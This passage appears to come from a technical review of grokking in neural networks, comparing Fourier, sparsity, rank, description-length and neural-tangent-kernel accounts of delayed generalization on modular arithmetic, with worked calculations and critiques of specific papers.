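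Their theorem generalizes this calculation. If the penalty is weak and the starting point meets a condition on the loss, the model first fits its data almost as if there were no penalty. It then takes time proportional to 1/(αβ) to approach the solution the penalty favors, where α is the learning rate and β is the penalty strength. Grokking occurs if that solution generalizes.

Weight decay could not replace the ℓ1 penalty in the list experiment. Thirty sums leave 70 directions undetermined, and weight decay leads to the list with the smallest ℓ2 norm, which is not the sparse one. With large starting values, the error on the true list still fell abruptly but never came close to zero, which Notsawo and colleagues call "grokking without understanding".

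Low-rank matrices gave a similar result. Given 70 of the 100 entries of a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 2, a model with a nuclear-norm penalty fitted those entries first and recovered the other 30 much later, as the unneeded singular values fell to zero one after another, starting with the smallest. An ℓ1 penalty did not produce grokking here unless the matrix was also extremely sparse. For the list, the researchers needed no penalty when they wrote each number as a product of several small weights, because gradient descent then favors sparse solutions by itself.

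On addition mod 97, ordinary weight decay and both new penalties led a small ReLU network to generalize late, and weaker penalties lengthened the delay. Under the ℓ1 penalty, the usual weight norm rose while the network generalized. A penalty therefore has to favor some property of a generalizing solution, and on modular addition, small norm, sparse weights and low rank all seem to work. This also suggests a broader form of circuit efficiency, measured by whichever penalty is in use.

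### The same algorithm in more neurons

Weight decay alone does not explain why most neurons drop out, because its penalty is no lower for a few strong neurons than for many weak ones. Suppose a ReLU neuron's incoming weights have norm u and its outgoing weights have norm v. Its effect on the output is proportional to uv, and for a given effect, the penalty u² + v² is smallest when u = v, where it equals 2uv. Two copies of the neuron, each with half the effect, therefore have the same minimum total penalty as one neuron with the full effect.

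In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) attribute the sparsity to how training distributes updates across neurons. They trained networks on addition mod 31 and estimated how many neurons the first hidden layer used with (Σa)²/Σa², where a is the norm of a neuron's outgoing weights. This equals the total number of neurons when all are equally strong. Ordinary training with the Adam optimizer used about 154 of 256 neurons. The researchers then rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every neuron. These networks also grokked and learned the same Fourier algorithm, but used about 254 neurons and had slightly lower test accuracy (97.6% against 99.8%). In networks with 2,048 neurons, ordinary training used 332 and training with rescaled gradients used 2,046.

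On this account, a neuron stays in use only if its gradient is large compared with the effect of weight decay. In ordinary training, some neurons get small gradients and fall out of use. This happened mostly during the delay. The number of neurons in use was close to 256 when the network first fitted its training set, had fallen by a third or more by the time test accuracy reached 95%, and changed little afterwards.

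The timing matches what Merrill and colleagues saw on parity, but the addition networks with equalized gradients grokked without losing neurons, so the loss is not necessary for grokking on addition. When the researchers equalized the gradients of a network that had already grokked, its computation spread over nearly all the neurons while test accuracy stayed above 98%. Equalizing gradients also spread the computation on sparse parity, but Sager and colleagues' parity networks generalized without a delay, so no one has tested whether a network can grok parity without a few neurons taking over.

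## Rank-based accounts: weights and training paths become low-dimensional

Sager and colleagues' addition networks used about 154 or about 254 neurons to run the same Fourier algorithm, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to the algorithm. The number of directions the weights use may be more stable. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the matrix that maps neurons to logits effectively had rank 10 after grokking. According to rank-based accounts, networks move from weights that use many directions to weights that use few, whatever the task. Related work looks for a similar reduction in the path the weights follow during training.

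### Counting directions

Roy and Vetterli introduced effective rank in 2007. If the shares p₁, p₂ and so on are the singular values divided by their sum, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

For example, two singular values in the ratio 3 to 1 have shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and an entropy of 0.562, so the effective rank is about 1.75.

Ordinary rank counts every singular value that isn't zero, however small. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, so small values hardly affect it. Some researchers instead count how many directions they need to reach 90% of the sum of squares. These measures can differ widely:

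| Singular values | Ordinary rank | Effective rank | Stable rank | Directions for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal values | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.11 | 1 |
| One of 10, ninety of 0.1 | 91 | 16.8 | 1.01 | 1 |

In the last row, the ninety small values make up almost half of the plain sum but less than 1% of the sum of squares, so whether that matrix counts as low-rank depends on the measure.

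Papers also use the term "effective rank" for different quantities. Yunis uses it for the entropy itself, without the exponential, and Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, uses it for the 90% count. Each paper's figures can show whether rank rises or falls, but the values are not comparable between papers.

### Rank falls when test loss falls

Yunis and colleagues reported in 2024 that grokking coincides with a fall in rank. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, with settings close to those of Nanda and colleagues. They also trained a plain 12-layer network, with 400 neurons per layer, on 2,000 images of handwritten digits. This network's weights started at eight times their usual size, and its weight decay was 0.01. The 2026 thesis describes both experiments more fully.

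In both networks, the effective rank of every layer's weight matrices fell as the test loss fell. For the transformer, this follows from the Fourier solution, as Yunis acknowledges. The digit network is more informative because its algorithm is much harder to work out.

A comparison of four set-ups for modular addition separates the effects of weight decay and data:

| Share used for training | Weight decay | Generalization | Rank of the weights |
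|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | none during the run | stays high |
| 30% | 1.0 | late | falls with test loss |
| 70% | none | gradual | falls in a similar way |
| 90% | none | early | low from the beginning |

Without weight decay, neither grokking nor low rank appeared when data was scarce, but both generalization and low rank appeared when data was plentiful. Low rank therefore accompanied generalization more closely than it accompanied weight decay. The evidence is a correlation over three random starting points per set-up, and generalization could cause the fall in rank rather than result from it.

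Weight decay alone can't lower effective rank, because it shrinks all singular values by the same proportion and so leaves each one's share of the total unchanged. For the rank to fall, the loss gradient has to keep restoring some of them. Yunis suggests that it restores the largest ones, because these matter most for the loss. In four larger networks, trained on images, speech and text, keeping only the top half of the singular values in nearly every matrix left the loss close to that of the full network. Stronger weight decay gave these networks lower rank, until it was so strong that the weights collapsed.

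Rank also distinguished memorizing from generalizing in an experiment without delayed generalization. Yunis trained a four-layer network without weight decay on photographs with either true or random labels. It fitted both sets perfectly, but its middle layers had a much higher rank with random labels. However, Yunis notes that a language model may have to memorize facts about rare words, which could rule out a low-rank solution.

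### How short a description the weights allow

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) treats rank as one part of a network's broader complexity. It starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. No procedure can compute this length in general, but the combined size of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it is an upper limit.

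Compressing the raw weights gives a poor estimate because most of their digits are noise from the random start and from training. The researchers therefore simplify the network first:

1. They replace each weight matrix with a version that keeps only its largest singular values, where this saves space.
2. They round the remaining numbers to multiples of a fixed step size.
3. They check that the training loss has changed by less than a set tolerance.
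4. They compress the result with bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program.

A search over the cutoff and the step size finds the smallest file that passes the check. The first step can reduce a 128 × 512 matrix from 65,536 numbers to 10 × (128 + 512) = 6,400 at rank 10. The full procedure produced files 30 to 40 times smaller than direct compression did.

DeMoss and colleagues used it to measure the complexity of transformers trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division mod 113. With regularization, complexity rose while the networks memorized and fell as they generalized. Without regularization, complexity stayed high and the networks did not generalize. The main results used a tolerance of 1 in the loss, which is large for a network that has fitted its training set, but complexity also rose and fell at other tolerances.

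Complexity rises because the network has to store individual answers. An answer mod 113 takes about 6.8 bits, so the roughly 2,550 training pairs for addition take about 17,400 bits if the network finds no pattern in them. A general rule has the same length for any number of pairs, so complexity falls once regularization removes the stored answers.

This argument is a form of the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that minimizes its own length plus the length of the data when encoded using the model. A lookup table doesn't reduce this total, because it moves the same information from the data into the model.

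The measure depends on rank. When the researchers rounded the weights without reducing their rank, the estimates were about twice as large, and for addition and subtraction with ordinary weight decay they no longer showed the rise and fall.

They also tried to produce simple networks directly, by adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = β · H, with β = 0.1,

where H is the spectral entropy, the logarithm of effective rank. Alongside the penalty, they used weight decay and added random noise to the weights at each step, so that the network could not store information in their finest digits. These networks grokked, and had lower rank and shorter descriptions than networks with weight decay alone. Because the noise and the penalty came together, that comparison does not show how much the penalty contributed.

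In theory, a short description guarantees good performance on new data. DeMoss and colleagues use a bound equal to the training error plus roughly √(K/2n), where K is the network's description length in bits and n is the number of training examples. For their addition task, the added term drops below 1 only if the whole network fits into about 5,100 bits, or 640 bytes. None of their networks was compressible enough for the bound to guarantee anything. So falling complexity is a sign of generalization in these experiments, but the theory does not yet explain why these networks generalize.

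### Training paths with few dimensions

In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), Yongzhong Xu (not the Xu of *To Grok Grokking*) studies how the weights move during training. Xu saved each attention matrix of a small transformer every 100 steps and subtracted its starting values. For each matrix, the 16,384 differences at each saved step form one row of a table. Once the columns are centered, the table's singular values measure how far the path extends in each direction. If one is much larger than the rest, the matrix has moved almost in a straight line, even if all its entries have changed.

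A low-dimensional training path does not imply low-rank weights. If every step added the same multiple of the identity matrix to the weights, the path would be a straight line, but the total change would have full rank.

In transformers that grokked arithmetic mod 97, one direction accounted for 68 to 83% of the variance along the training path. A long random walk in many dimensions already has about 61% of its variance along one direction, but Xu found the grokking runs 5 to 20 standard deviations above a random-walk baseline, so the concentration is real. However, it does not clearly separate grokking from memorizing, because networks trained without weight decay, which did not grok, also had fairly high percentages.

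Xu's other method uses only recent training steps. It computes the inner product of every pair of updates in a run of, say, 20 successive updates. The resulting 20 × 20 table is called a Gram matrix, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the updates. For example, the two updates (2, 0) and (2, 1) have the Gram matrix with rows (4, 4) and (4, 5). Its eigenvalues are about 8.53 and 0.47, so one direction accounts for 95% of the squared movement. Xu calls the few leading directions the spectral edge, and a gap separates them from the rest.

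The gap between the second and third eigenvalues shrank 15- to 111-fold in all 12 arithmetic runs that grokked. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), also by Xu, covers bracket and command tasks as well as arithmetic. The change preceded grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay and occurred in one of the 24 runs without it. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes the same compression on the bracket and command tasks.

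The shrinking gap is a consistent marker, but its meaning is unclear. An absolute gap also shrinks when all updates get smaller, so it does not measure dimension alone. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), Xu interprets the shrinking gap as the top two directions separating from the others. But a smaller gap between the second and third directions means they are less separated, and Xu's earlier paper describes them as becoming harder to distinguish. That paper also compared ratios, which do not depend on the overall size of the updates. Before grokking, the ratio across the main gap averaged 1.40 with weight decay and 2.83 without, so updates were more concentrated in the runs without weight decay, which only memorized.

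Xu argues that the equations behind this analysis hold for any type of network, and that the architecture affects them only through the curvature of the loss and the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel. But all the reported tests used transformers. On an earlier task, adding marked numbers in a string, Xu found training paths of three or four dimensions in transformers that had only attention layers. When the usual layers of neurons were added, the paths no longer collapsed to so few dimensions.

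### Do the leading directions correspond to Fourier waves?

If training moves the weights mainly in a few directions, movement along them might build the Fourier algorithm. To test this, Xu shifted a grokked network's attention weights slightly along each leading direction and measured how much its internal activity changed for every input pair (a, b). Xu then averaged the changes over all pairs with the same sum mod 97, which gave 97 numbers, and used a Fourier transform to measure how much of their variation lay at a single frequency. If the variation were spread evenly, each frequency would account for about 2% of it.

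For addition, the three leading directions all peaked at frequency 25 or 26, with 33%, 16% and 40% of the variation at the peak. The fourth direction, which lay outside the spectral edge, had 18% at frequency 8. The leading directions therefore had similar peak frequencies, but they were not always closer to a pure wave than the fourth.

Multiplication initially showed no clear pattern. Every nonzero number mod 97 is a power of 5, and multiplying two such numbers adds their exponents. When Xu grouped the pairs by the sum of their exponents, all three leading directions peaked at frequency 29, and the first direction's share rose from 5% to 32%. For subtraction, the directions had different frequencies and were no more concentrated than the others. For a² + b², none of Xu's five groupings revealed a dominant wave.

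Xu concludes that training selects the same frequencies that the finished network uses, but the evidence for this match is weak. Xu cites Nanda and colleagues for a frequency of 25 in a mod 97 network, but their main network used modulus 113, and 25 was not among its key frequencies. Frequencies also vary with the random initialization, so showing a match would require taking the directions and the finished weights from the same run.

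Another difficulty is that a leading direction can reflect weight decay more than learning. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) split each update into its gradient and weight decay parts for models trained to track how deeply brackets are nested or to translate commands such as "jump left twice" into actions. Before grokking, the gradient supplied 98% of the movement along the leading direction on the bracket task and 89% on the command task. At grokking, it supplied only 5% and 0.2%. On the command task, the direction at that point carried almost no information about the computation.

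Even so, removing the two leading directions from the bracket network's attention weights cut its accuracy by 26 to 62 percentage points, while shifting the weights slightly along the main direction hardly changed its output. Xu's explanation is that the direction's orientation matters but movement along it does not. There may be a simpler explanation. Weight decay pulls the weights straight toward zero, so a direction it dominates probably lies close to the weight vector itself. Removing that direction would remove much of the network, while a small step along it would only rescale the weights.

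### Measures without knowledge of the task

Researchers can compute effective rank, description length and the Gram matrix from only the weights or their updates and, at most, the training loss, so they can use these measures on a digit classifier or a speech recognizer whose algorithm nobody knows. They can't apply the Fourier account's restricted and excluded loss to such networks, because those measures require knowing that the network uses waves.

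However, these measures do not identify the computation. Xu's link to Fourier waves depended on choosing the right grouping of the inputs, and multiplication looked unstructured until Xu used exponents. Low rank also does not show that a computation is correct. Suppose a network has learned addition mod 113, and we move every row of its final matrix down one place, with the last row going to the top. The network now answers a + b + 1, which is always wrong, but the matrix has the same singular values. Low rank can therefore help predict generalization only among networks that already fit their training data.

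## The kernel account: the network's features change after it fits the data

Rank and description length summarize a network's weights. The neural tangent kernel instead records how its outputs respond when the weights change.

### Lazy and rich training

For a network with a single output f(x), let ∇f(x) be the list of slopes of that output, one for each weight. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs is the inner product

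K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The kernel measures how far a small training step on input x moves the output for input x′. For a network with many logits, it has one value for every pair of inputs and every pair of logits.

Take a network with only four weights, f(x) = v₁w₁x₁ + v₂w₂x₂, and start every weight at 1. Its kernel is

K(x, x′) = (v₁² + w₁²)x₁x₁′ + (v₂² + w₂²)x₂x₂′,

which at the start gives both inputs a coefficient of 2. Suppose the training data require the output to change by 8x₁. The product v₁w₁ has to rise from 1 to 9, so v₁ and w₁ both rise to 3, and the first coefficient goes from 2 to 18. The network now responds nine times as strongly to the input that matters. This is rich training, also called feature learning.

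Now multiply the network's output by 1,000 and ask for the same change of 8x₁. The product v₁w₁ only has to reach 1.008. The two weights rise by 0.4%, and the balance between the two inputs in the kernel hardly moves. This is lazy training, in which the network closely follows the approximation

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x) · (θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ stands for the starting weights. The slopes at the start act as fixed features, and training only decides how much of each to use.

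The kernel over a whole training set is a matrix, and its eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the examples. With squared loss and a fixed kernel, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue Λ shrinks as exp(−Λt) over training time t. The network therefore learns a pattern with Λ = 1 fifty times as fast as one with Λ = 0.02. Davies and colleagues assumed such speeds in their pattern model, but here we can compute them from the network.

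### Grokking as a late change of features

Kumar and colleagues proposed that a network groks when it starts lazy, fits its training data with its initial features, and develops better features later. They named three conditions for the delay in generalization. The initial features must be poorly suited to the task, the features must change slowly, and the training set must be large enough for good features to generalize but not so large that test loss follows training loss.

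Their main example was a task with a numerical target, ½(β · x)², which is half the square of a hidden weighted sum of D inputs. Each neuron applied the function h + εh²/2 to its own weighted sum h. In the initial kernel, linear functions have an eigenvalue of 1/D, while quadratic functions, including the target, have an eigenvalue of only 2ε/D². A network restricted to its initial features needs on the order of D²/(2ε) examples to learn the target, while one that can change its features needs closer to D. With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, grokking is possible between about 100 and 10,000 examples. In a run without weight decay, the network first fitted its data partly with a linear function, which raised the test loss. Much later, its weights turned toward β, and the test loss then fell.

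The researchers controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a factor α. Larger values lengthened the delay and small ones removed it. Very large values led to a poor final test loss, because the network's features barely changed. The same factor controlled the delay on handwritten digits and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues used for modular addition. Larger starting weights had the same effect as a larger α, which probably explains why earlier studies linked grokking to a large initial weight norm.

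Another experiment kept the same network but changed the task, using eigenvectors of the initial kernel as labels. With the top eigenvector, the network generalized at once. With the 70th it grokked, and with the 100th it never generalized. This is good evidence that the match between the initial features and the task matters, not only the speed at which features change.

If lazy training causes the delay, a different starting point should avoid it. *Position* (2025) therefore describes grokking as a case of poor initialization, and recommends smaller starting weights or larger targets to put the network in the rich regime from the beginning. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives a mathematical analysis in which the network converges quickly to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly toward the rich one. In that analysis, weight decay triggers or speeds up the drift.

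### Why fixed features fail on modular addition

Many different networks fail to generalize on modular addition at first, so the poor fit of their initial features is unlikely to come from the design of any one network. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, traced the poor fit to a symmetry of the task. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, and its random starting weights treat all symbols alike. It would therefore do equally well on average if the symbols for a, b and c were shuffled before training. This means that a method that learns the addition table must also learn every shuffled version.

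Ordinary training can do this because the network adapts its features to whichever table it is trained on. A kernel method uses a kernel fixed before training, and its prediction is always a weighted sum of n functions, K(x, x₁) to K(x, xₙ), one for each training example. There are so many shuffled tables, and they differ so much, that sums of n functions cannot approximate most of them unless n is comparable to the number of possible examples.

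Mohamadi and colleagues proved this for a version of the task in which the network receives one of p³ triples (a, b, c) and must output p if a + b = c and zero otherwise. For some constant C, any kernel method with this symmetry that trains on fewer than Cp³ triples has an expected error at least half that of always answering zero. They proved a similar limit for the usual task, where the network receives one of only p² pairs (a, b) and picks c.

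Networks outside the lazy regime can generalize from less data. If a network fits its training data and its largest weight is small, it generalizes from a share of the triples that shrinks roughly as 1/p, or a share of the pairs that shrinks roughly as 1/p^(1/3). On the usual task, which uses pairs, making p eight times larger therefore roughly halves the share of the table the network needs.

Measurements agree with these two results. In networks with one hidden layer, Mohamadi and colleagues found that the kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training set, then changed drastically. Smaller starting weights could eliminate the gap between the training and test curves.

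The proof leaves C unspecified, so it can't establish whether a training share of 30% or 50% is too small for a kernel. The proof also shuffles the symbols for a and b independently. A network that shares one embedding between a and b lacks this symmetry, which is consistent with the early success of such networks on mirror-image pairs. Neither result shows how long a network takes to leave the lazy regime.

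### The error that weight decay leaves behind

Pracher and colleagues derived a time from what happens after the network fits its training data. They first observe that a network with weight decay never fits the data exactly, even when its training accuracy is perfect.

Let y be the list of target outputs, f the network's outputs, and σ = f − y the remaining error, or residual. J is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every weight, so the kernel is K = JJᵀ. With a loss of half the sum of squared errors and a weight decay of λ, very small training steps change the weights according to

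dθ/dt = −Jᵀσ − λθ.

Multiplying by J gives the change in the outputs, and therefore in the residual:

dσ/dt = −Kσ − λJθ.

The last term still contains the weights. To remove it, the derivation assumes a homogeneous network of degree D, meaning that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the outputs by cᴰ. A ReLU network with two layers of weights and no biases has D = 2, because the factor c enters once in each layer. Differentiating this rule at c = 1 gives Jθ = Df, and f is σ + y, so

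dσ/dt = −(K + Dλ)σ − Dλy.

If the kernel stays fixed, each of its eigenvectors can be treated separately. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue Λ, the residual stops changing when

σ = −[Dλ / (Λ + Dλ)] · y.

The fraction in brackets is the share of that target component the network leaves unfitted. With D = 2 and λ = 0.01, Dλ is 0.02. For Λ = 1, the share is 0.02/1.02, or about 2%. For Λ = 0.02, it is 0.02/0.04, or 50%. Training accuracy can still be 100% because the stronger components are enough to give the correct answer the highest logit on every training example.

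The unfitted share is therefore largest for the components that the initial features represent worst. Without weight decay, this share would be zero for every component with a positive eigenvalue.

(Training software usually averages the squared errors instead of summing them, which weakens the data term and makes the equivalent λ much larger. In one of Pracher and colleagues' runs, a weight decay setting of 0.000025 corresponded to λ ≈ 2.9.)

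### How the remaining error strengthens the right features

In a real network, the residual changes the kernel. In the four-weight example, training raises an output that is too low by increasing both v₁ and w₁. This also increases the kernel coefficient v₁² + w₁², so correcting the output in one direction makes the network more responsive in that direction.

For modular addition, Pracher and colleagues follow a single Fourier wave that forms part of the target. Let Λ now be the kernel's strength along this wave, y the size of the wave in the target, and σ the residual along it. For a two-layer network, they obtain

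dσ/dt ≈ −(Λ + 2λ)σ − 2λy

dΛ/dt ≈ −aσ − 2λΛ.

The coupling a measures how much a correction along the wave strengthens the kernel along that wave. If a is positive and the output falls short of the target (σ is negative), the term −aσ makes Λ grow. The last term, weight decay, makes Λ shrink. A wave absent from the target (y = 0) leaves no lasting residual and fades. Waves in the target can keep growing after the network has fitted its training examples.

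The delay follows if the residual settles much faster than the kernel changes. It then stays close to its resting value, −2λy/(Λ + 2λ), and the second equation becomes

dΛ/dt = 2λ · [ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ].

The factor λ now multiplies the whole right-hand side because weight decay produces both the residual that drives the growth and the shrinkage that opposes it. A weaker decay therefore slows the whole process. For small λ, the time to reach a given strength is proportional to 1/λ. Each training step covers an amount of time proportional to the learning rate η, so the number of steps is proportional to 1/(ηλ), and halving either η or λ doubles the delay. In 1/(ηλ) steps, weight decay alone would shrink the weights to about 37% of their size.

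There is also an upper limit on useful weight decay. Growth stops at

Λ* = −λ + √(λ² + ay),

which falls as λ rises. With ay = 1, it is 0.99 for λ = 0.01 and 0.41 for λ = 1. If Λ* is lower than the strength at which test margins cross zero, the network never generalizes, however long it trains. Still stronger decay prevents it from fitting the training set at all.

### Tests on thousands of networks

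To test these predictions, Pracher and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on addition mod 23, using every combination of 84 learning rates and 90 weight decay strengths. All 7,560 networks started with the same weights and trained on the same 368 of the 529 pairs for 24,000 steps.

The outcomes fell into the expected regions. When the product ηλ was small, networks memorized the training data and did not generalize in time. When it was larger, they grokked. Strong decay made some networks forget what they had learned, including one that reached 94.8% training accuracy and ended at 20.4%. Very high learning rates made training unstable.

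Among the networks that grokked, the step at which test accuracy first reached 10% was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). The border between memorizing and grokking was near ηλ = 0.00011, so networks that generalized within the limit took up to about 2.6/(ηλ) steps. For example, in one run with η = 2.36 and λ = 0.000118, 1/(ηλ) is about 3,600 steps, and the network reached 90% test accuracy at step 8,300.

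The match was only approximate. When weight decay was weak, halving it raised the learning rate needed at the border by a factor of about 2.25, where the simple rule gives 2. The full formula followed the border only after the researchers fitted its constants to the border data. The fitted starting strength and the strength required for generalization differ by just 0.03%, which, taken literally, would mean that the kernel hardly has to grow. The predicted times also needed a correction factor of about 25. Pracher and colleagues treat the fitted constants as effective values, not measurements, so the grid supports the form of the dependence on η and λ but provides little evidence about how much the kernel changed.

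They then trained 1,890 small transformers on the same pairs for 60,000 steps each. The regions looked similar, and the time to 80% test accuracy again scaled with 1/(ηλ). The median time was 0.92/(ηλ).

The scaling alone doesn't show that features change, because ridge regression with fixed features has it too. More direct evidence comes from a run on addition mod 97, in which the researchers made a 97 × 97 table of how strongly training on examples with one answer moved the correct logit for examples with another. Periodic structure in the table sharpened between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was already high for much of that time. The table's leading eigenvectors also turned into waves.

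They also tested the effect of changing the kernel directly. They trained 40 pairs of networks, with identical starting weights and data within each pair. For the first 3,000 of 30,000 steps, one member of each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel toward that of another network already trained on the task. The penalty reduced the average time to 50% test accuracy from 20,200 steps to about 13,500, so early changes to the kernel can speed up later generalization. But the target kernel may have contained information about how the answers are related, because it came from a trained network. The experiment therefore doesn't show that kernel growth determines how quickly a network generalizes without such help.

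### What the derivation assumes

Several conditions limit the result, and the experiments test them unevenly:

- **Homogeneity.** Biases, normalization layers and attention all break it. For any smooth model trained with squared loss, the residual still contributes to the change of the kernel, but the decay terms no longer have fixed coefficients. The transformer results suggest that the time scaling survives this.
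- **One mode.** The equations follow one wave and assume that neither the kernel nor the residual mixes it much with others.
- **Locally constant coupling.** The coefficient a must be positive and change slowly. In a two-layer network, doubling all the weights quadruples a, so the assumption can hold only over a limited part of training. Nothing in the symmetry of the task guarantees that a is positive.
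- **A fast residual.** The residual settles at the rate Λ + 2λ, while weight decay acts on the kernel at the rate 2λ. For the weak component in the numerical example, these are 0.04 and 0.02. The two are least separate exactly where the unfitted share is largest.

The theory also covers only squared loss and plain gradient descent on the whole training set, whereas most grokking experiments use cross-entropy and AdamW. Pracher and colleagues used squared loss and plain gradient descent even for their transformers. The residual vanishes without weight decay, so this mechanism can't explain the run in which Kumar and colleagues saw grokking with no weight decay, and late feature learning may have more than one cause.

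### Do the kernel's directions match Fourier waves?

If feature learning builds the Fourier algorithm, the main eigenvectors of a trained network's kernel should correspond to the algorithm's waves. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) tested this on addition mod 29. The network, which had 512 hidden neurons that squared their inputs, trained on 70% of the pairs and grokked at around epoch 90.

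When sorted by size, the kernel's eigenvalues dropped steeply in two places, which set apart two groups of 56 eigenvectors each. The first group, present before training, matched the waves in a and the waves in b. With p = 29 there are 14 frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine, which makes 28 waves for each number. The second group matched the waves in a + b and a − b, and the drop that set it apart appeared at grokking. Neurons that square a sum of waves should produce both kinds of wave. The eigenvectors, and so the features, changed smoothly through the transition even though accuracy jumped.

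Lin suggests that one could perhaps have predicted the network's use of Fourier features from the kernel at initialization, which seems too strong. Every function of a that averages to zero is a combination of the 28 waves in a, so the first group shows only that the kernel separates functions of a from functions of b. Any other complete set of patterns in a would match that group equally well. The same applies to the second group, although its appearance shows that the network has begun to treat the sum as a separate quantity.

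A one-layer transformer provides better evidence for waves in particular. The leading eigenvectors in several of its layers matched the network's key frequencies, which differed from run to run. This match is informative because a few frequencies cannot represent every possible vector.

Lin hoped that the method would find features in networks whose algorithm nobody knows, and saw some directions that looked interpretable in a language model with 270 million parameters. In November 2026, Lin announced in *Progress Report* (Lin, 2026) that this programme would get lower priority. Lin had planned to use mean-field theory, which replaces many interacting neurons with their average behaviour, to find out whether, beyond modular addition, a gap still opens in the eigenvalues once features form and the eigenvectors still rotate toward those features. Lin still describes the match on modular arithmetic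 as striking, but it is a finding about small networks on a task whose solution was already known, and it does not establish the method as a way to discover features.

### A clock for the Fourier algorithm

The kernel and Fourier accounts describe much of the same process. The kernel's strength along a wave depends on the input and output weights that He and colleagues tracked in their growth equations, just as v₁² + w₁² depends on v₁ and w₁ in the four-weight example. The growth of a wave in the Fourier account is therefore the same change as the strengthening of the kernel along that wave.

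The kernel account adds a prediction about timing. Pracher and colleagues' equations show how the delay depends on the learning rate and weight decay, up to a constant that one still has to measure for each kind of network.

The kernel equations in turn depend on the Fourier account. In principle, a kernel has as many eigenvectors as there are training outputs, and its definition doesn't identify which ones matter for new inputs. For modular addition, the addition table identifies them, because each answer's target is a sum of products that pair a wave in a with a wave in b of the same frequency. The equations then track one of these waves. They don't determine which few of the 56 possible frequencies a transformer will keep at p = 113, because that depends on competition between frequencies, and the equations describe only one mode.

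Without such a basis, one can still measure how much the kernel changes, but the amount is a poor guide to when a network will generalize. Pracher and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which an image classifier's kernel changed substantially long before its test accuracy improved.

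## How Fourier, sparse and low-rank descriptions translate into one another

Most accounts describe a grokked network as simpler than a memorizing one, but they define simplicity differently. A simple network has few frequencies in the Fourier account, few neurons in the sparse account, few singular directions in rank accounts, and a small weight norm in the circuit-efficiency account. Some of these properties imply others algebraically, and two small matrices illustrate most of the relations.

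### Two matrices that give the same answers

Take a 7 × 7 table of logits with a row for each correct answer a and a column for each candidate c. In the first version, the entry is cos(2π(a − c)/7), the score from the worked example for p = 7 at frequency 1. The top row is 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22, 0.62, and each later row is the same list shifted one place. No entry is zero. With w = 2π/7, the angle-difference identity gives

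cos(w(a − c)) = cos(wa)cos(wc) + sin(wa)sin(wc).

Each product on the right is a rank-1 matrix, because all its rows are multiples of one list, so the sum has rank 2. The squares of each wave's seven values add up to 3.5, and the two waves are perpendicular, so both singular values are 3.5.

The second version is the identity matrix, which has 1 where c = a and 0 everywhere else. Its rank is 7, and it contains every frequency in equal strength:

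identity = (1/7) · [1 + 2cos(w(a − c)) + 2cos(2w(a − c)) + 2cos(3w(a − c))].

| | One-wave matrix | Identity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero entries | 49 | 7 |
| Frequencies | 1 of 3 | all 3, plus a constant |
| Rank | 2 | 7 |
| Norm | 4.95 | 2.65 |
| Margin | 0.38 | 1 |

Both matrices give the correct answer the highest score in every row. The one-wave matrix uses fewer frequencies and has lower rank, while the identity has fewer nonzero entries and a smaller norm. The difference in norm grows when the matrices are scaled to equal margins, because the one-wave matrix needs a norm of 13.1 to reach a margin of 1.

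Small norm and few frequencies can also conflict in whole networks. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) analyzes networks with one hidden layer that add mod p, and measures their weights with a nonstandard norm. A network with the widest margin for a given norm must use every frequency, though each neuron must use only one. The paper's example has 4(p − 1) neurons, eight per frequency.

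Weight decay can still favor low rank when two weight matrices A and B act in succession with no activation between them. Mehendale and Chopra point to the inequality

‖A‖² + ‖B‖² ≥ 2‖AB‖∗,

where ‖AB‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the product's singular values. Shrinking A and B therefore limits that sum. A single singular value of 2 and four singular values of 1 give the same ordinary norm, but the sums are 2 and 4, so the penalty favors fewer directions. What the task requires can outweigh this preference. The two 7 × 7 matrices both have a nuclear norm of 7, but at a margin of 1 the one-wave matrix needs 18.6.

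### From frequencies to rank

The argument for the one-wave matrix extends to any weight matrix M with a row for each number c. If every column is a sum of waves at the same m frequencies, then

M[c, j] = Σₖ (cos(wₖc) · uₖ[j] + sin(wₖc) · vₖ[j]),

where j labels the columns and uₖ and vₖ say how much of each wave a column contains. All the columns are combinations of the same 2m lists, so the rank is at most 2m. A constant term can add one more.

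In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, five key frequencies limit the matrix from neurons to logits to a rank of at most 10, and they report an effective rank of 10. "Five frequencies" and "rank 10" therefore describe the same finding. The match does not independently test the bound, because they chose the ten directions by looking for sine and cosine waves.

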